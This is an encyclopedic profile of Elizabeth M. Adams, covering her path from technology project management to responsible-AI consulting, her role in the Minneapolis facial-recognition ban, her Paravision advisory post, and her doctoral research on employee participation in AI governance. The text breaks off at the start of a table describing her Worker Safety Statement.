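# Elizabeth M. Adams: from technology projects to responsible-AI consulting

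## Her career in technology before AI ethics

Elizabeth M. Adams is an American technologist from St. Paul, Minnesota, who advises organisations on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and teaches and speaks about the subject. For most of her working life she managed technology projects for companies and government agencies, many of them around Washington, D.C. After moving back to Minnesota she campaigned for public oversight of police surveillance in Minneapolis, where the city council banned the city's use of facial recognition in February 2021. She also held a fellowship at Stanford University, earned a doctorate on the leadership of responsible AI and set up a consulting firm, EMA Advisory Services. Adams came to AI ethics from project management, rather than from computer science, law or philosophy as people often do, and she bases much of her argument about who should answer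 for an AI system on that experience.

A few terms come up throughout her work. In April 2022, Adams told a business-school audience that AI is "basically training a computer model to think like a human", only much faster (University of St. Thomas, *Ethics Leader Pushes for More Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). More exactly, most AI today is software that finds patterns in many examples and uses them to classify, predict or produce something. *Responsible AI* is the practice of designing, buying and using such systems under stated ethical principles, with named people accountable for the effects. *Facial recognition* is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find a person's identity.

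*Algorithmic bias* is error or disadvantage that affects one group of people more than another because of how a system works. It can occur without ill will. If a company trains hiring software on its past hires, and few of them were women, the software can learn to mark down applications that look like women's. Adams's most frequent example is software that analyzes faces. Tiffany Johnson's July 2026 profile for the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, *The Rondo Native Reshaping How Minneapolis Thinks About AI*, cites an MIT Media Lab study with error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The programs in that study guessed whether a face was male or female rather than identifying the person. The figures are therefore good evidence that software can read some faces far less accurately than others, but they don't measure the error rate of police searches.

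### Projects in the Washington area

Almost all public information about Adams's early career comes from biographies that she or her hosts supplied for conferences, podcasts and fellowships. They agree on the outline. Stanford PACS's *Elizabeth Adams*, a profile from the university's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, credits her with 20 years of leading technology initiatives in the Washington metropolitan area. Stanford HAI's *Elizabeth Adams* and Stanford CCSRE's *Civic Tech* contain almost the same sentence, so the three pages amount to a single account. A 2021 speaker biography from Generation W, a Florida organisation, adds that she led these initiatives "for various Intelligence Agencies".

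The fullest list of organizations whose projects Adams has worked on is in HR Gazette's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Influence D&I in the Office*, which accompanies a podcast she recorded in February 2020. According to that piece, she has led teams of specialists in implementing technology and financial projects for the telephone companies Sprint and Nextel, the retailer Best Buy, the manufacturers 3M, Motorola, General Motors and ITT, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, and "several large Intelligence Agencies".

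"For" could mean that these organisations employed her or that they were clients of her employer. The only source that gives job titles, AI Speakers Agency's *Elizabeth M. Adams*, is weak because the page exists to sell bookings. It lists three employers: Princeton Information, where she was a senior project consultant; Sotera Defense Solutions, a defence contractor; and Delta Global Services, where she was a performance manager. It gives her title at Sotera as "Senior Director of the Department of Defence", which cannot be literally right, since the department is part of the US government and Sotera was a private company. Most likely she directed Sotera's work for the department. If the titles are broadly correct, at least some of the famous names in the HR Gazette list were probably clients she served through a consultancy or contractor, a common arrangement in the Washington area, where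 agencies buy much of their technology work from outside firms. But neither source links any of those names to a particular employer.

The biographies also do not date any of these jobs. The list names Sprint and Nextel separately, so it may include work from before they merged in 2005. Fannie Mae and Nextel had their head offices in or near Washington, while Best Buy and 3M are Minnesota companies, which suggests that the list covers work in both places. The totals given for her years of experience are less helpful because they do not increase over time. HR Gazette has "over 25 years" in February 2020, an interview from 2022 has 25, and SXSW's *Elizabeth Adams*, written for a 2024 festival appearance, has "over two decades". SXSW also replaces the company names with "Fortune 500 companies and various government organizations". If the HR Gazette figure is accurate, her career began by the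 mid-1990s. She told Johnson in 2026 that she was working around Washington about ten years earlier, so she was probably still there around 2016.

Outside work, Adams served on the boards of the Washington branches of the National Black MBA Association and Dress for Success, a charity that helps women find employment, according to HR Gazette. It also lists a past board seat at a YMCA in north Minneapolis.

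### Thomson Reuters and the return to Minnesota

By February 2020 Adams was back in Minnesota and, according to HR Gazette, working on technology integration at the information company Thomson Reuters, in a job that also covered cybersecurity, data ethics and AI governance. Technology integration means getting separate systems, often from different suppliers, to work together. It can involve the other three fields when, for example, a company connects a new AI tool to its customer records. Someone has to check that the connection is secure (cybersecurity), that it is right to share customers' information with the tool (data ethics), and that the right people have approved the tool and will monitor it (AI governance).

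HR Gazette gives no job title, starting date or project for the post. Its description shows that her paid work already touched on AI governance before she had her own firm, but not that she set the company's policy. The Stanford pages describe her in nearly the same words, with "AI Ethics" in place of "Data Ethics" and without the employer's name.

She also co-chaired the company's Black Employee Network, an employee-led group. She left the company some time after February 2020. The 2021 Generation W biography does not list Thomson Reuters among her roles, and when the network held a panel on generative AI for Black History Month in 2024, Thomson Reuters (2024) introduced her as chief executive of EMA Advisory Services. The panel, which included Thomson Reuters' chief product officer and head of engineering, covered how large language models work, how bias can appear in data and how to address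 its effects on AI products.

### Degrees and certificates

Adams earned a bachelor's degree in business management from Bethel University and an MBA from Capella University. *Elizabeth Adams*, her teaching page at the University of Minnesota, lists both degrees and gives project management as the subject of the MBA. She was still studying for the MBA in February 2020, according to HR Gazette, and Generation W listed it as complete in 2021. She also holds a graduate certificate in leadership development from Johns Hopkins University and a certificate in diversity and inclusion from Cornell University. Her doctorate in business administration followed in 2024, the year given with her name in Pepperdine Graziadio Business School's *Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams Named Visiting Scholar at Umeå University*.

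Her professional certificates say more about the daily work. HR Gazette lists four:

- Project Management Professional (PMP), the Project Management Institute's qualification for people who run projects.
- ITIL version 3, a set of practices for running computer services once they are in use, including how to handle faults and changes.
- Security+, an entry-level qualification in computer security. The US Defense Department has long accepted it from contractors in many security roles, which may be why a project manager around Washington would take it.
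- Agile Scrum Master, for leading teams that build software in short cycles and revise the plan after each one.

CompTIA, an American trade association, issues the Security+ certificate, though one later biography credits it to EXIN, a Dutch examining body. EXIN gave exams in ITIL, so the error may come from confusing the two certificates.

### What a project manager sees

That biography accompanies a 2022 interview for the Pacific Telecommunications Council (PTC), a trade body for telecommunications companies. In the interview, Adams calls herself a "program/project manager by trade", meaning someone who delivers individual projects or coordinates several related ones. She also says that her "line of sight is across the entire AI lifecycle", by which she means everything from the first discussion of a business case, through getting and using the data, to the effects on society.

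Hiring software is an example of why the project manager's position matters. The first decision is whether software is a sensible way to reduce the hours the personnel department spends reading applications. Then somebody picks the data, perhaps ten years of past applications, which reflect the company's habits during those years. The designers must define a good candidate, say a person who stayed for two years and got good reviews. Testers choose whether to report one overall accuracy figure or a separate one for each group of applicants. At deployment the company decides whether a recruiter treats the software's score as advice or whether a low score ends the application, and afterwards someone has to deal with complaints. The project manager has to keep track of all these stages, while an engineer may see only the middle ones and a lawyer only the contract.

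Adams takes much the same approach with a company that is considering AI. She asks what the business case is, whether ethical principles and practices are in place, who could be affected, how the company will reduce the risks, and who should have a say while the system is being built. She described this process to PTC as "asking lots and lots of questions".

The order of the work also matters, because by the time a tester finds that the hiring software marks down one group, the company has paid for the data and promised the personnel department a delivery date, and going back is expensive. Adams made a related argument in June 2022 at an event held by CNA, a research organisation in Virginia. CNA (2022) reported her as saying that acting before a tool is in use makes the community more likely to accept it and people less likely to abuse it. She added that early engagement can prevent "technophobia",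 so she was presenting it as a way to adopt technology well, not only as a way to restrain it.

A project manager follows a system through its whole lifecycle but seldom has to examine the model and work out why its errors fall where they do, and none of Adams's biographies lists building or testing machine-learning models among her work. "Who could be impacted?" is the right question to ask about hiring software, but someone with technical skill still has to measure the answer. Organisations also usually judge project managers on delivering on time and within budget, which gives them a reason to avoid awkward questions. Her view of the lifecycle therefore explains where she thinks responsibility should lie better than it explains why a project manager would take it on. The explanation for that has to come from her account of what happened in Minnesota.

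### The turn to AI ethics

Adams told Johnson of the technology she handled around Washington, "We didn't call it AI then; it was more math and statistics." Many people did call it AI in 2016, and the term dates from the 1950s, so her remark probably describes her own workplaces, where a program that scored or sorted records was considered analysis. If today's AI grew out of methods that companies and agencies had used for years, questions about whom those methods serve are just as old. Adams draws that conclusion in the same interview, saying that people have lived with algorithms in their phones, apps and social media for years without reading the privacy terms, and that generative AI changed how many people could use the technology directly.

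She says her thinking changed after she moved back to Minnesota, where she started to notice how ordinary people dealt with these systems and how institutions used them, including for surveillance. "It wasn't working for everyone, specifically Black and brown communities," she told Johnson. She connects this to her background as a fifth-generation Minnesotan who grew up in Rondo, the historically Black neighbourhood of St. Paul that highway builders cut through in the 1950s and 1960s. She says her great-great-grandfather was the city's first Black firefighter, and in the early 1970s her mother founded a newspaper, the Selby Digest, to report on the community and help local merchants reach it.

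Grimes and Cantafio, who hosted Adams on a podcast, give a somewhat different account. In *Navigating the Storm of Responsible AI*, they write that "transformative experiences with AI bias" led her into the field, which sounds more personal than watching what happened to others. The two accounts are compatible, and Adams may well mean both. But the account in Johnson's profile is more reliable, because it is in Adams's own words and the hosts' summary does not describe a particular incident.

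Her early articles help date her turn to AI ethics. Stanford PACS lists two blog posts from October 2018, *3 Reasons to Care about AI – For Black Women in Tech* and *5 Ways to Super-Charge Your #TechLife*, and three articles she posted on LinkedIn in July 2019: *3 Ways to Promote Inclusive Decision Making*, *How to Foster Inclusion & Trust in Artificial Intelligence Work Groups* and *Diversity & Inclusion Leadership Skills Needed in Artificial Intelligence*. She was therefore writing about AI and race before her Stanford fellowship, and well before the campaign in Minneapolis reached its vote. In 2018 she was addressing Black women who worked in technology, and by the following summer she was addressing the people who run AI teams. None of these early titles mentions city government.

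She explained her views on the same themes in 2022. She argued that Black women have a stake in AI because it fails them in particular ways, and the University of St. Thomas report of her talk mentions programs that take Black women for men and others that struggled to identify Oprah Winfrey and Michelle Obama. She also said the field offers "opportunities to see yourself and to help fix some of the challenges". On decision-making, she told the St. Thomas audience that a company needs "the right people, the right voices at the table" while designing the technology, and that they should come from all disciplines because the problem is not only technical. On trust, she told PTC that employees need to believe the systems they work on are ethical, and need answers about automated decisions and their own future alongside the machines.

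The case for inclusion is strongest when it describes something that can happen in a meeting. A woman whose face a camera has failed to read is more likely than her colleagues to ask how well the product works on faces like hers. Her question must then lead to a test, and she needs enough standing to delay the release if the result is bad. A team without anyone like her could find the same fault by reporting error rates for each group. On this view, mixed teams make it more likely that someone will ask for the measurement, and they work best in a company that has already agreed to act on it. That may be why Adams wrote about inclusion and leadership skills in the same month.

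By the time of the HR Gazette podcast in February 2020, Adams had led workshops on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, video surveillance and predictive analytics (the use of past data to forecast what people will do). She was also a city-appointed member of the Racial Equity Community Advisory Committee in Minneapolis.

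## Surveillance policy in Minneapolis and the Stanford fellowship, 2019 to 2021

The committee seat gave Adams a formal but limited role in city policy, since only the city council can pass the laws an advisory committee recommends. For her Stanford fellowship, she proposed to build on Minneapolis's Strategic and Racial Equity Action Plan by adding "technology considerations such as transparent tech design", according to Stanford CCSRE. The project covered facial recognition, video surveillance, police body camera data, and bail algorithms, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit another offence.

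Minneapolis controlled only some of these. It could set rules for its own officers' body cameras, but state judges decide bail, and the facial recognition system its police used belonged to Hennepin County. "Transparent tech design" is also a remedy only for technology that stays in use. Adams came to a different remedy, a ban, through a coalition.

### The fellowship

Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab and Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity (CCSRE) hosted Adams as a fellow. The fellowship was non-resident, so she could stay in Minnesota, where she still worked for Thomson Reuters in February 2020. Stanford PACS lists two terms, 2019–2020 and 2020–2021, while CCSRE calls her a 2020 fellow. These may well be the same appointment, since 2020 overlaps both academic years, but it is unclear whether she started in 2019 or 2020. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI)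 separately lists her as a network affiliate.

Stanford PACS counts 30 presentations and speeches by Adams during the fellowship, in addition to a town hall on police surveillance. She also became the Minneapolis ambassador for the network Women in AI and wrote some children's books.

During the same years, Adams was a "Key Constituent" of the United Nations 3C Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence. The roundtable is named after recommendation 3C in a 2019 UN panel report, which concerns keeping people accountable for what autonomous systems do. She also belonged to an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, where she helped develop standards for "AI nudging" and "emotion AI". Nudging steers people's choices through the way a system presents them, as when an app makes one button much easier to find than another. Emotion AI tries to infer what people feel from their faces, voices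 or behaviour, so it raises some of the same questions as facial recognition.

### From a broad oversight law to a single ban

In 2020, Restore the Fourth Minnesota, a privacy group named after the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, formed a coalition against surveillance in Minneapolis with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota and other organisations. The coalition was called POSTME, for Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology and Military Equipment. Generation W lists Adams as a founding member and co-lead.

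The coalition wanted a law, also called POSTME, that would have left elected representatives to decide whether and how the city used each surveillance technology, after residents had received enough information to support or oppose it. In a 2021 interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a Restore the Fourth organiser named Chris said the coalition preferred this to separate bans because technology changes too fast for legislators to write a new policy for every device.

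The coalition took the idea to Steve Fletcher, a council member who had already worked on surveillance. In February 2020 the city adopted non-binding data privacy principles, including a promise not to collect data "unless there is a reason to do so". On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and the protests that followed put the council under heavy pressure to change policing. Chris told EFF that the coalition turned to facial recognition because a comprehensive law needed input from too many parties, while a narrower measure could pass. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that many people also feared police were using the software to identify and punish protesters.

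In 2018 a Minneapolis police spokesperson said that the department had no plans to use facial recognition. But county records showed that its staff had accessed facial recognition software 237 times over five years, according to Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021). They used it through the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office, which ran searches for many agencies. Minneapolis was by far its biggest client. Outside agencies' use of the sheriff's system grew from 18 times in 2015 to 308 times in 2019 and 516 times in the first nine months of 2020, according to an earlier Star Tribune report quoted in Techdirt's *Minneapolis, Minnesota Becomes The Latest Major City*.

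The Minneapolis figure amounts to slightly less than one search a week, which is few for a big-city police force. The records do not show how many searches led to arrests, rightful or wrongful. The campaign's case therefore depended more on evidence about the technology in general, and on the fact that police had used it without telling the public, than on any known local victim.

Fletcher gave notice of the ordinance on 2 October 2020. The coalition advertised an online meeting on 26 January 2021 where residents could question the idea and give him their views (ACLU of Minnesota, *POSTME Community Feedback Session*, 2021). The ACLU of Minnesota and POSTME then published an open letter in which 18 local and national organisations, including Amnesty International, Black Visions Collective, Jewish Community Action and EFF, warned against the "automation of systemic discrimination".

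A council committee took public comment on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that all 31 letters received supported the ordinance and that the full council passed it unanimously on 12 February without discussion. By Motherboard's count, Minneapolis was the 16th American city to ban police use of facial recognition.

### What the ordinance forbids

*Ordinance No. 2021-006* (Fletcher, 2021) applies to every city department, officer and employee. It defines facial recognition as an automated or partly automated process that helps to identify or verify a person, or to capture information about them, from their face. Including captured information makes the definition wider than the usual one, so software that guesses a person's sex or mood would seem to be covered even if it never produces a name.

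The city may not acquire or keep facial recognition software, pay another party for access to it, or sign a contract that helps another party improve it. It also may not knowingly request or use the results of someone else's search. For example, a detective with a picture from a shop's camera may not run it through the software, ask the sheriff's office to do so, or follow up a name she knows came from such a search. Using the name without knowing its source does not violate the ordinance, but if she later learns the source, she must stop using the name, and the city must delete it as far as the law allows.

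That last case worried Tony Webster, the journalist who had sued the sheriff's office and revealed its use of the technology in 2016. He told the Minnesota Daily, the University of Minnesota's student newspaper, that there might be a "wink wink" relationship between the two agencies. The concern extended beyond Minneapolis. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* cites officials in six of 17 cities with restrictions who said their police could still get access through loopholes, usually clauses that let them use state, federal or private systems. Minneapolis closed the most obvious loophole by banning requests to other agencies. But police often cannot tell how a tip originated, and a rule about knowing use can do little in those cases.

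The ordinance allows some ordinary uses of facial recognition. Employees may unlock their phones with their faces, and the city may use the technology to blur faces in recordings or to control entry to staff workplaces, provided that employees can opt out. The city may also buy a product whose facial recognition can't be removed, if the department tells the council about the feature and doesn't use it.

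For anything else, a department must ask the council for an exception and explain why it needs the technology, how it would use it and how it would keep that use within the approved limits. The council must then hold a public hearing, and may grant the exception only if the use is consistent with preventing discrimination and promoting privacy, transparency and public trust. Every year afterwards, the department must send the City Clerk a summary of what it did. This is close to what POSTME wanted for all surveillance technology, except that here the technology is banned by default.

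Enforcement is weaker. An employee who intentionally breaks the rules faces discipline, and the City Clerk must report violations to the council every year. A resident can ask a court to order the city to comply, but only after giving it 30 days to fix the problem, and the ordinance creates no right to damages. The ordinance also bars improperly obtained information from proceedings under the city's own jurisdiction. State courts hear serious criminal cases, so that rule would probably not help a defendant police found through a forbidden search.

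Police Chief Medaria Arradondo objected that the council had acted "without any consideration or conversation, insight or feedback" from him. He argued that with proper research and discussion, police could use the technology while respecting privacy and other legal protections. Munira Mohamed, a policy associate at the ACLU of Minnesota, replied in the Star Tribune that her organisation had raised the matter at its quarterly meetings with him. She added that it had spoken to the mayor's office only that week, hoping the office would contact the chief. Both accounts can be true, because he knew about the campaign but it seems that nobody asked him to comment on the draft. That omission is awkward for Adams, who tells companies to involve everyone with a stake early, although police opposition would hardly have changed a unanimous vote.

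### Who deserves the credit

Generation W's biography says Adams's "leadership led to" the ban. Stanford PACS says she "contributed to" it, and the summary of Johnson's profile credits her with "helping ban" the technology. The last two descriptions are more modest and fit the evidence better.

Adams took part in public events on surveillance. ACLU of Minnesota's *Police Surveillance Town Hall* lists her on a panel of five with Fletcher, though Stanford PACS says she led a town hall of that name. Her Stanford list of talks also includes a community feedback session on surveillance oversight, apparently the one in January 2021. But the Star Tribune, the Minnesota Daily and EFF all describe the campaign without mentioning her. The Star Tribune quotes Chris Weyland as the POSTME organiser and credits the coalition with leading the effort to draft the ordinance. The Minnesota Daily says Fletcher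 led, with support from the ACLU.

Adams's absence from news reports does not prove that she did little, because reporters tend to call council members and organisations with press offices. Stanford PACS also describes her as wanting to "get into the back rooms" so that others can be "out front". Such work leaves few traces and is hard to check. None of these accounts identifies a clause she drafted or a council member she persuaded.

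The protests probably mattered more than any one organiser. Mohamed told Motherboard that nobody could know how the original POSTME law would have fared without Floyd's murder, but that it would have been harder to sell to the average white, middle-aged resident. The coalition contributed by having a proposal and a willing council member ready when the public mood changed. As one of its leaders, Adams can fairly claim some of the credit for that preparation.

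Stanford PACS also credits her with contributing to "procedures for public oversight of technology purchases by local government". This is accurate if it refers to the exception process in the ordinance, but premature if it refers to the broader POSTME law, which EFF's interviewee still hoped to get passed after the ban.

### The city's later decisions

The council has since returned to the subject several times. In September 2025 it passed a "surveillance technology contracts ordinance" 13 to 0, according to Civic Meetings Twin Cities' *City Council September 11, 2025* (2025). The ordinance's title suggests control over what the city buys, which was central to the POSTME proposal, but the entry does not give its terms or link it to the coalition. In December, the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 9 Update* (2025) described a stronger law separating the city from federal immigration enforcement.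 The law bars the use of city data and technology, including surveillance video and licence plate readers, for immigration enforcement, and also covers the city's contractors.

In July 2026 the council considered an offer from the manufacturer Skydio of a free 75-day police drone trial in Ward 4, in north Minneapolis. The drones would have flown to the scene of emergency calls. LaTrisha Vetaw, who represents the ward, argued that the trial would be worthwhile if it saved one life. Opponents pointed to weak privacy safeguards and to Skydio's contracts with the federal immigration agency ICE, and the proposal failed on a 6–6 vote, as Canizares (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Drone Contract Fails in 6-6 Council Vote*. More than 40 residents had attended a hearing the week before. The public heard about the technology and elected members voted on it before police could use it, as the coalition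 had asked in 2020.

### The error rates behind the campaign

The campaign relied heavily on the 2018 MIT study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The study found an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women, which was very poor given that random guessing would be wrong half the time. But an ACLU of Minnesota appeal presented the study's figures to residents as error rates for facial recognition. The Minnesota Daily departed further from the study by reporting that darker-skinned women were "nearly 35% more likely to be misidentified".

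The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, provided better evidence on identification. In 2019 it published tests of 189 algorithms. When comparing one photograph with another, many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. In NIST's later tests, the best programs miss very few true matches in good photographs, but false match rates still differ between groups. False matches are the more dangerous error in police work because they can lead officers to the wrong person.

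The MIT figures record how badly some products performed in 2018, but the ordinance does not depend on them. One of its findings is that the technology is less accurate for women and people of colour, while others concern surveillance of communities of colour, privacy and free speech. Mohamed made the same distinction during the campaign, arguing that police use these tools disproportionately against communities of colour "regardless of accuracy". Better software would resolve the accuracy problem but could worsen the others, because a system that reliably recognises everyone can also track them more effectively.

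### Advising Paravision

Adams made her most contested choice of these years in January 2021, weeks before the council's vote, when she became chief AI ethics advisor to Paravision, a San Francisco company that develops and sells facial recognition. Paravision said that she would make its workforce more aware of ethical issues and lead "the next phase of tech inclusion". The company would also build her process, Ethical Tech Design, into how it developed products and dealt with partners.

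Paravision published its AI principles at the same time, under the headings "ethically trained" and "conscientiously sold". Ethical training meant using enough varied data, obtaining the rights to it, and testing for gaps in performance. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision answers face biometrics ethics concerns with AI Principles*, the company would vet customers, avoid countries that the US State Department and human rights groups identified as rights violators, and forbid the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons. It would restrict, but not rule out, sales to police, defence and intelligence agencies.

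The promise about data rights related to a recent problem at Paravision, which had also traded as Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition in the app, used faces from their photographs to develop its technology, and kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts. A settlement announced in the same month as Adams's appointment required the company to delete the algorithms it had built with those images. An ethics adviser was plainly useful to Paravision's reputation at that moment, but the company also had specific faults to correct.

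In the announcement, Adams said that Paravision had shown "a deep desire" to develop and use the technology ethically, and that she wanted to guide it towards an inclusive and thoughtful approach. This is consistent with her Stanford project, in which she asked for transparent design. A person can also believe both that police should not use a product yet and that someone should improve it. She also did not conceal the connection, since Generation W's biography lists the Paravision post and her leadership of POSTME almost side by side.

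The two roles conflict if the objection is to surveillance itself. Paravision's principles did not rule out sales to police, whose use of the technology POSTME wanted to end in Minneapolis. The ordinance also forbids the city to sign contracts that help another party improve facial recognition, and helping a developer improve was part of Adams's job. She did not break the rule, which bound only the city, but it shows that the campaign wanted much more than fairer software. The announcement does not mention any power for her to stop a sale. Without that power, she could influence how well the product worked across different groups more easily than who bought it.

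On balance, the post fits her own approach to responsible AI better than it fits the ban she campaigned for. It is harder to judge how much difference she made at Paravision, because the announcement describes plans rather than results. She held the post for more than a year, and in April 2022 Biometric Update's *Paravision advisor urges new perspective for responsible AI* still listed it as her title, alongside chief executive of EMA Advisory Services.

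## Doctoral research on leadership and employees' part in AI

While advising Paravision, Adams was studying for a Doctor of Business Administration (DBA) at Pepperdine University's Graziadio Business School in California. The degree is for working managers who want to research a problem from practice. Alfonso Berumen, a consultant who earned it in 2022, says in the school's *Executive DBA Alumni* that a DBA is meant to change how managers work, whereas a PhD is meant to add to scholarly theory. Adams's research fits that description, since most of it leads to advice for company leaders. In April 2022 Biometric Update mistakenly called her degree a PhD and gave its subject as AI bias, which was only roughly right.

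### The dissertation

Pepperdine Graziadio Business School's *Graziadio Commencement Program 2024* (2024) lists her dissertation as *Leadership of Responsible AI: Employee Stakeholder Participation in the Creation of RAI Shaping Artifacts*. "RAI" stands for responsible AI, and an *employee stakeholder* is an employee with a legitimate interest in how the employer uses AI and a claim to be heard about it. The dissertation was about how employees take part in writing the documents that guide how their company designs and uses AI, such as an ethics statement. Adams calls these documents "artifacts".

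Her project originally focused on a different group. When she presented it to other doctoral students in June 2022, its subtitle referred to "African American Stakeholder Participation", according to the programme of the *2022 DBA and CAR Conference* (2022). John Mooney, an information systems professor, was her research mentor in both years. Neither programme gives a reason for the change in focus.

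The first version was closer to her articles for Black women in technology and to the campaign in Minneapolis. The second covers employees of every background, but it leaves out people who don't work for the company, such as rejected job applicants or residents recorded by police cameras. Employees can sometimes speak for outsiders, as customer-service staff do for customers. But they also have their own interests, and outsiders didn't choose them as representatives.

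The full text does not seem to be public. Pepperdine University's online list, *Theses and Dissertations*, includes work by at least six people who received the same degree at the same ceremony, but nothing by Adams under 2024 or 2025. Information about her method and findings therefore comes from Adams and her hosts. The summary of *Increase Engagement For Responsible AI Programs*, an episode of Andreas Welsch's podcast What's the BUZZ?, describes doctoral research on engagement in "Fortune 10 companies and startups". The Fortune 10 are the ten American companies with the highest revenue, so the study apparently covered both some of the country's largest employers and some very young companies. These are hard to compare, because a very large company may have a department for AI ethics, while employees at a startup can ask the founder directly.

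### Shared leadership and the seven questions

Adams calls her framework Leadership of Responsible AI. In 2022 she defined it for PTC as a "shared leadership function between technical and non-technical leaders" who adopt procedures for putting responsible AI into practice. These leaders build knowledge and skills throughout a product's life and create the artifacts that guide its design. Under this definition, the head of customer service would share responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes with the head of engineering.

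Adams wants the duty shared this widely because many people handle a product before it reaches the public. In her April 2022 talk at the University of St. Thomas, she pointed to those who approve the budget, assign the teams, write the marketing, train the users and answer the customers. Each of them has a chance to question the product, Biometric Update reported. According to the university, she named Microsoft and Salesforce as companies that were involving their entire workforce.

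The seven questions she gave PTC turn this into something a team could use in a meeting. A case from her later interviews is a good test of them. As Adams wrote in *Worker safety in the age of AI*, a 2025 article for the Kyndryl Institute, the publishing arm of a computer services company, a customer-care employee could not answer a customer's questions about the company's AI chatbot. The employee thought the trouble came from the company's failure to ask for their view, and said it left them frustrated and unable to help at a critical moment. Adams does not identify the company or what the chatbot did. Suppose it answered questions about bills for an internet provider:

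1. **What is the business case?** The chatbot should shorten the telephone queue. Part of the saving disappears if confused customers then ring the staff, so the company needs an estimate of those calls.
2. **What are some likely scenarios?** The chatbot tells a customer that he owes a late fee, and he telephones to ask why. Customer-care staff could list dozens of cases like this from memory.
3. **Are AI ethics principles and practices in place?** A principle might promise customers an explanation. The matching practice would be a guide that lets the employee give one.
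4. **How might this affect people's ability to thrive?** This is the vaguest of the seven. For customers it might mean still being able to reach a person, and for staff it might mean a job that doesn't consist entirely of angry calls.
5. **Who could be affected?** Customers, plainly, but also the employees who take over when the chatbot fails and who may lose hours when it succeeds.
6. **What are the strategies for reducing risk?** The chatbot could hand difficult cases to a person, along with a record of the conversation, and a named manager could have the power to switch it off.
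7. **Which stakeholders should take part in design and development?** Customer-care staff should try the chatbot before customers do.

The answer to the seventh and last question affects all the others. A team that works through the list in order will settle the business case and the scenarios before it invites the people who know most about both. Adams may not intend a strict sequence, but a company would do better to start with the last question. The list also has no rule for when to stop a project, so a team could answer every question honestly, find the answers worrying and launch anyway, unless somebody has the authority to refuse.

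Sharing the duty makes that harder to arrange, because each leader can assume that another will object. *Who Should Own AI*, a 2026 report from Catalyst, a non-profit that works on women's advancement in business, partly supports Adams. Its survey of 2,891 European leaders found that companies already share accountability across levels and functions for complex outcomes that affect people. But the report also warned that "distributed responsibility without deliberate design creates risk", and recommended building accountability into decision rights and performance reviews. The survey covered how companies manage inclusive culture, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Still, the seven questions lack this kind of built-in accountability, which for the chatbot would mean making somebody's annual review depend partly on whether staff could explain it.

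### Human oversight and the comparison with cybersecurity

Two other statements from 2022 help explain why Adams considers ordinary employees so important. In February, World Summit AI asked her in *An Interview with Elizabeth M. Adams* (2022) what her biggest fear about AI was. She answered that without a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks automated decisions and can overrule them, "AI will determine the need for ethics" because people rely on algorithms to decide. She seems to mean that if nobody reviews the decisions, the system determines which cases deserve a second thought.

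In the chatbot case, the customer reached a person who knew too little about the system to explain or correct it. Oversight of this kind requires someone with information about the system and the authority to correct it, and a company has to provide both before customers start calling.

In the same interview, Adams predicted that within five years, without regulation, the owners of data and AI patents would determine the future of work. Giving employees a say could help counter this, but only within their own organization.

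She also said in the St. Thomas talk, "We need to think about responsible AI like we think about cybersecurity." The comparison works well for training and reporting. Companies once left security to specialists, but many now teach every employee how to recognise a suspicious email and where to send it, because an attacker can get in through anyone's account. A fault in an AI system can likewise appear anywhere in the company, often far from the people who built it.

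The comparison holds less well for incentives. Nobody at the company benefits from a stolen password, so reporting one helps everyone. Reporting that a profitable chatbot misleads customers may cost a colleague a bonus, and people can disagree in good faith about whether an answer was misleading. Reporting an AI problem therefore takes more courage than reporting a suspicious email, which is one reason Adams later focused so much on retaliation.

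### The 51 interviews

Adams's main published evidence is in the Kyndryl Institute article. She writes that her research most recently included 51 interviews at 15 companies. A recurring theme was that many employees feel excluded from important conversations about AI. They see themselves as stakeholders in the company's success and as representatives of its customers, but they have no established way to raise concerns or offer ideas. She also found employees who were "energized by AI", and argues that those who use it a lot at home bring experience that their employers overlook.

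Adams does not mention her dissertation in the article, so it is unclear whether these interviews were the doctoral study. They probably overlap with it at least in part, because the subject is the same, the article appeared within about a year and a half of her graduation, and 15 companies could easily include both giants and startups. Some of the interviews may date from her postdoctoral work, though. Pepperdine Graziadio Business School's *Elizabeth Adams Secures Prestigious Visiting Scholar Appointment at Umeå University* lists employee stakeholder participation among the topics of that work.

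Adams writes in the article that she went through "more than 3,000 hours of transcripts", which can't be right as it stands because it would mean about 59 hours for each interview. She may have meant the time she spent on the transcripts, although that would be 75 weeks of full-time work. Or she may have meant 3,000 pages, which would be a believable 59 pages per interview. The error does not undermine what the employees told her, but this is the only figure she gives for the amount of material behind the finding.

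Fifty-one people is a respectable number for a study that looks for themes in long interviews. It averages between three and four people per company, which is too few to describe any one company. "Many" could mean twenty people or forty-five. Adams does not describe how she chose the companies or the employees, and people with a grievance about AI may have been more willing to talk. One of her questions was "How might you participate in Responsible AI practices if asked?" This is a good way to collect ideas, but it may also lead people to notice that they haven't been asked.

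The finding is still credible because it is modest. Few companies have a formal procedure for consulting customer-care staff about software, so it would be surprising if those staff felt well consulted.

### The Worker Safety Statement

Adams's remedy is a document she calls a Worker Safety Statement. She extends "safety" beyond protection from physical harm to mean that employees can speak up without fear of punishment, contribute without being exploited and challenge the company's use of AI. The statement has four parts, and she assigns executives to most of them.

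| Part | What it would contain | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
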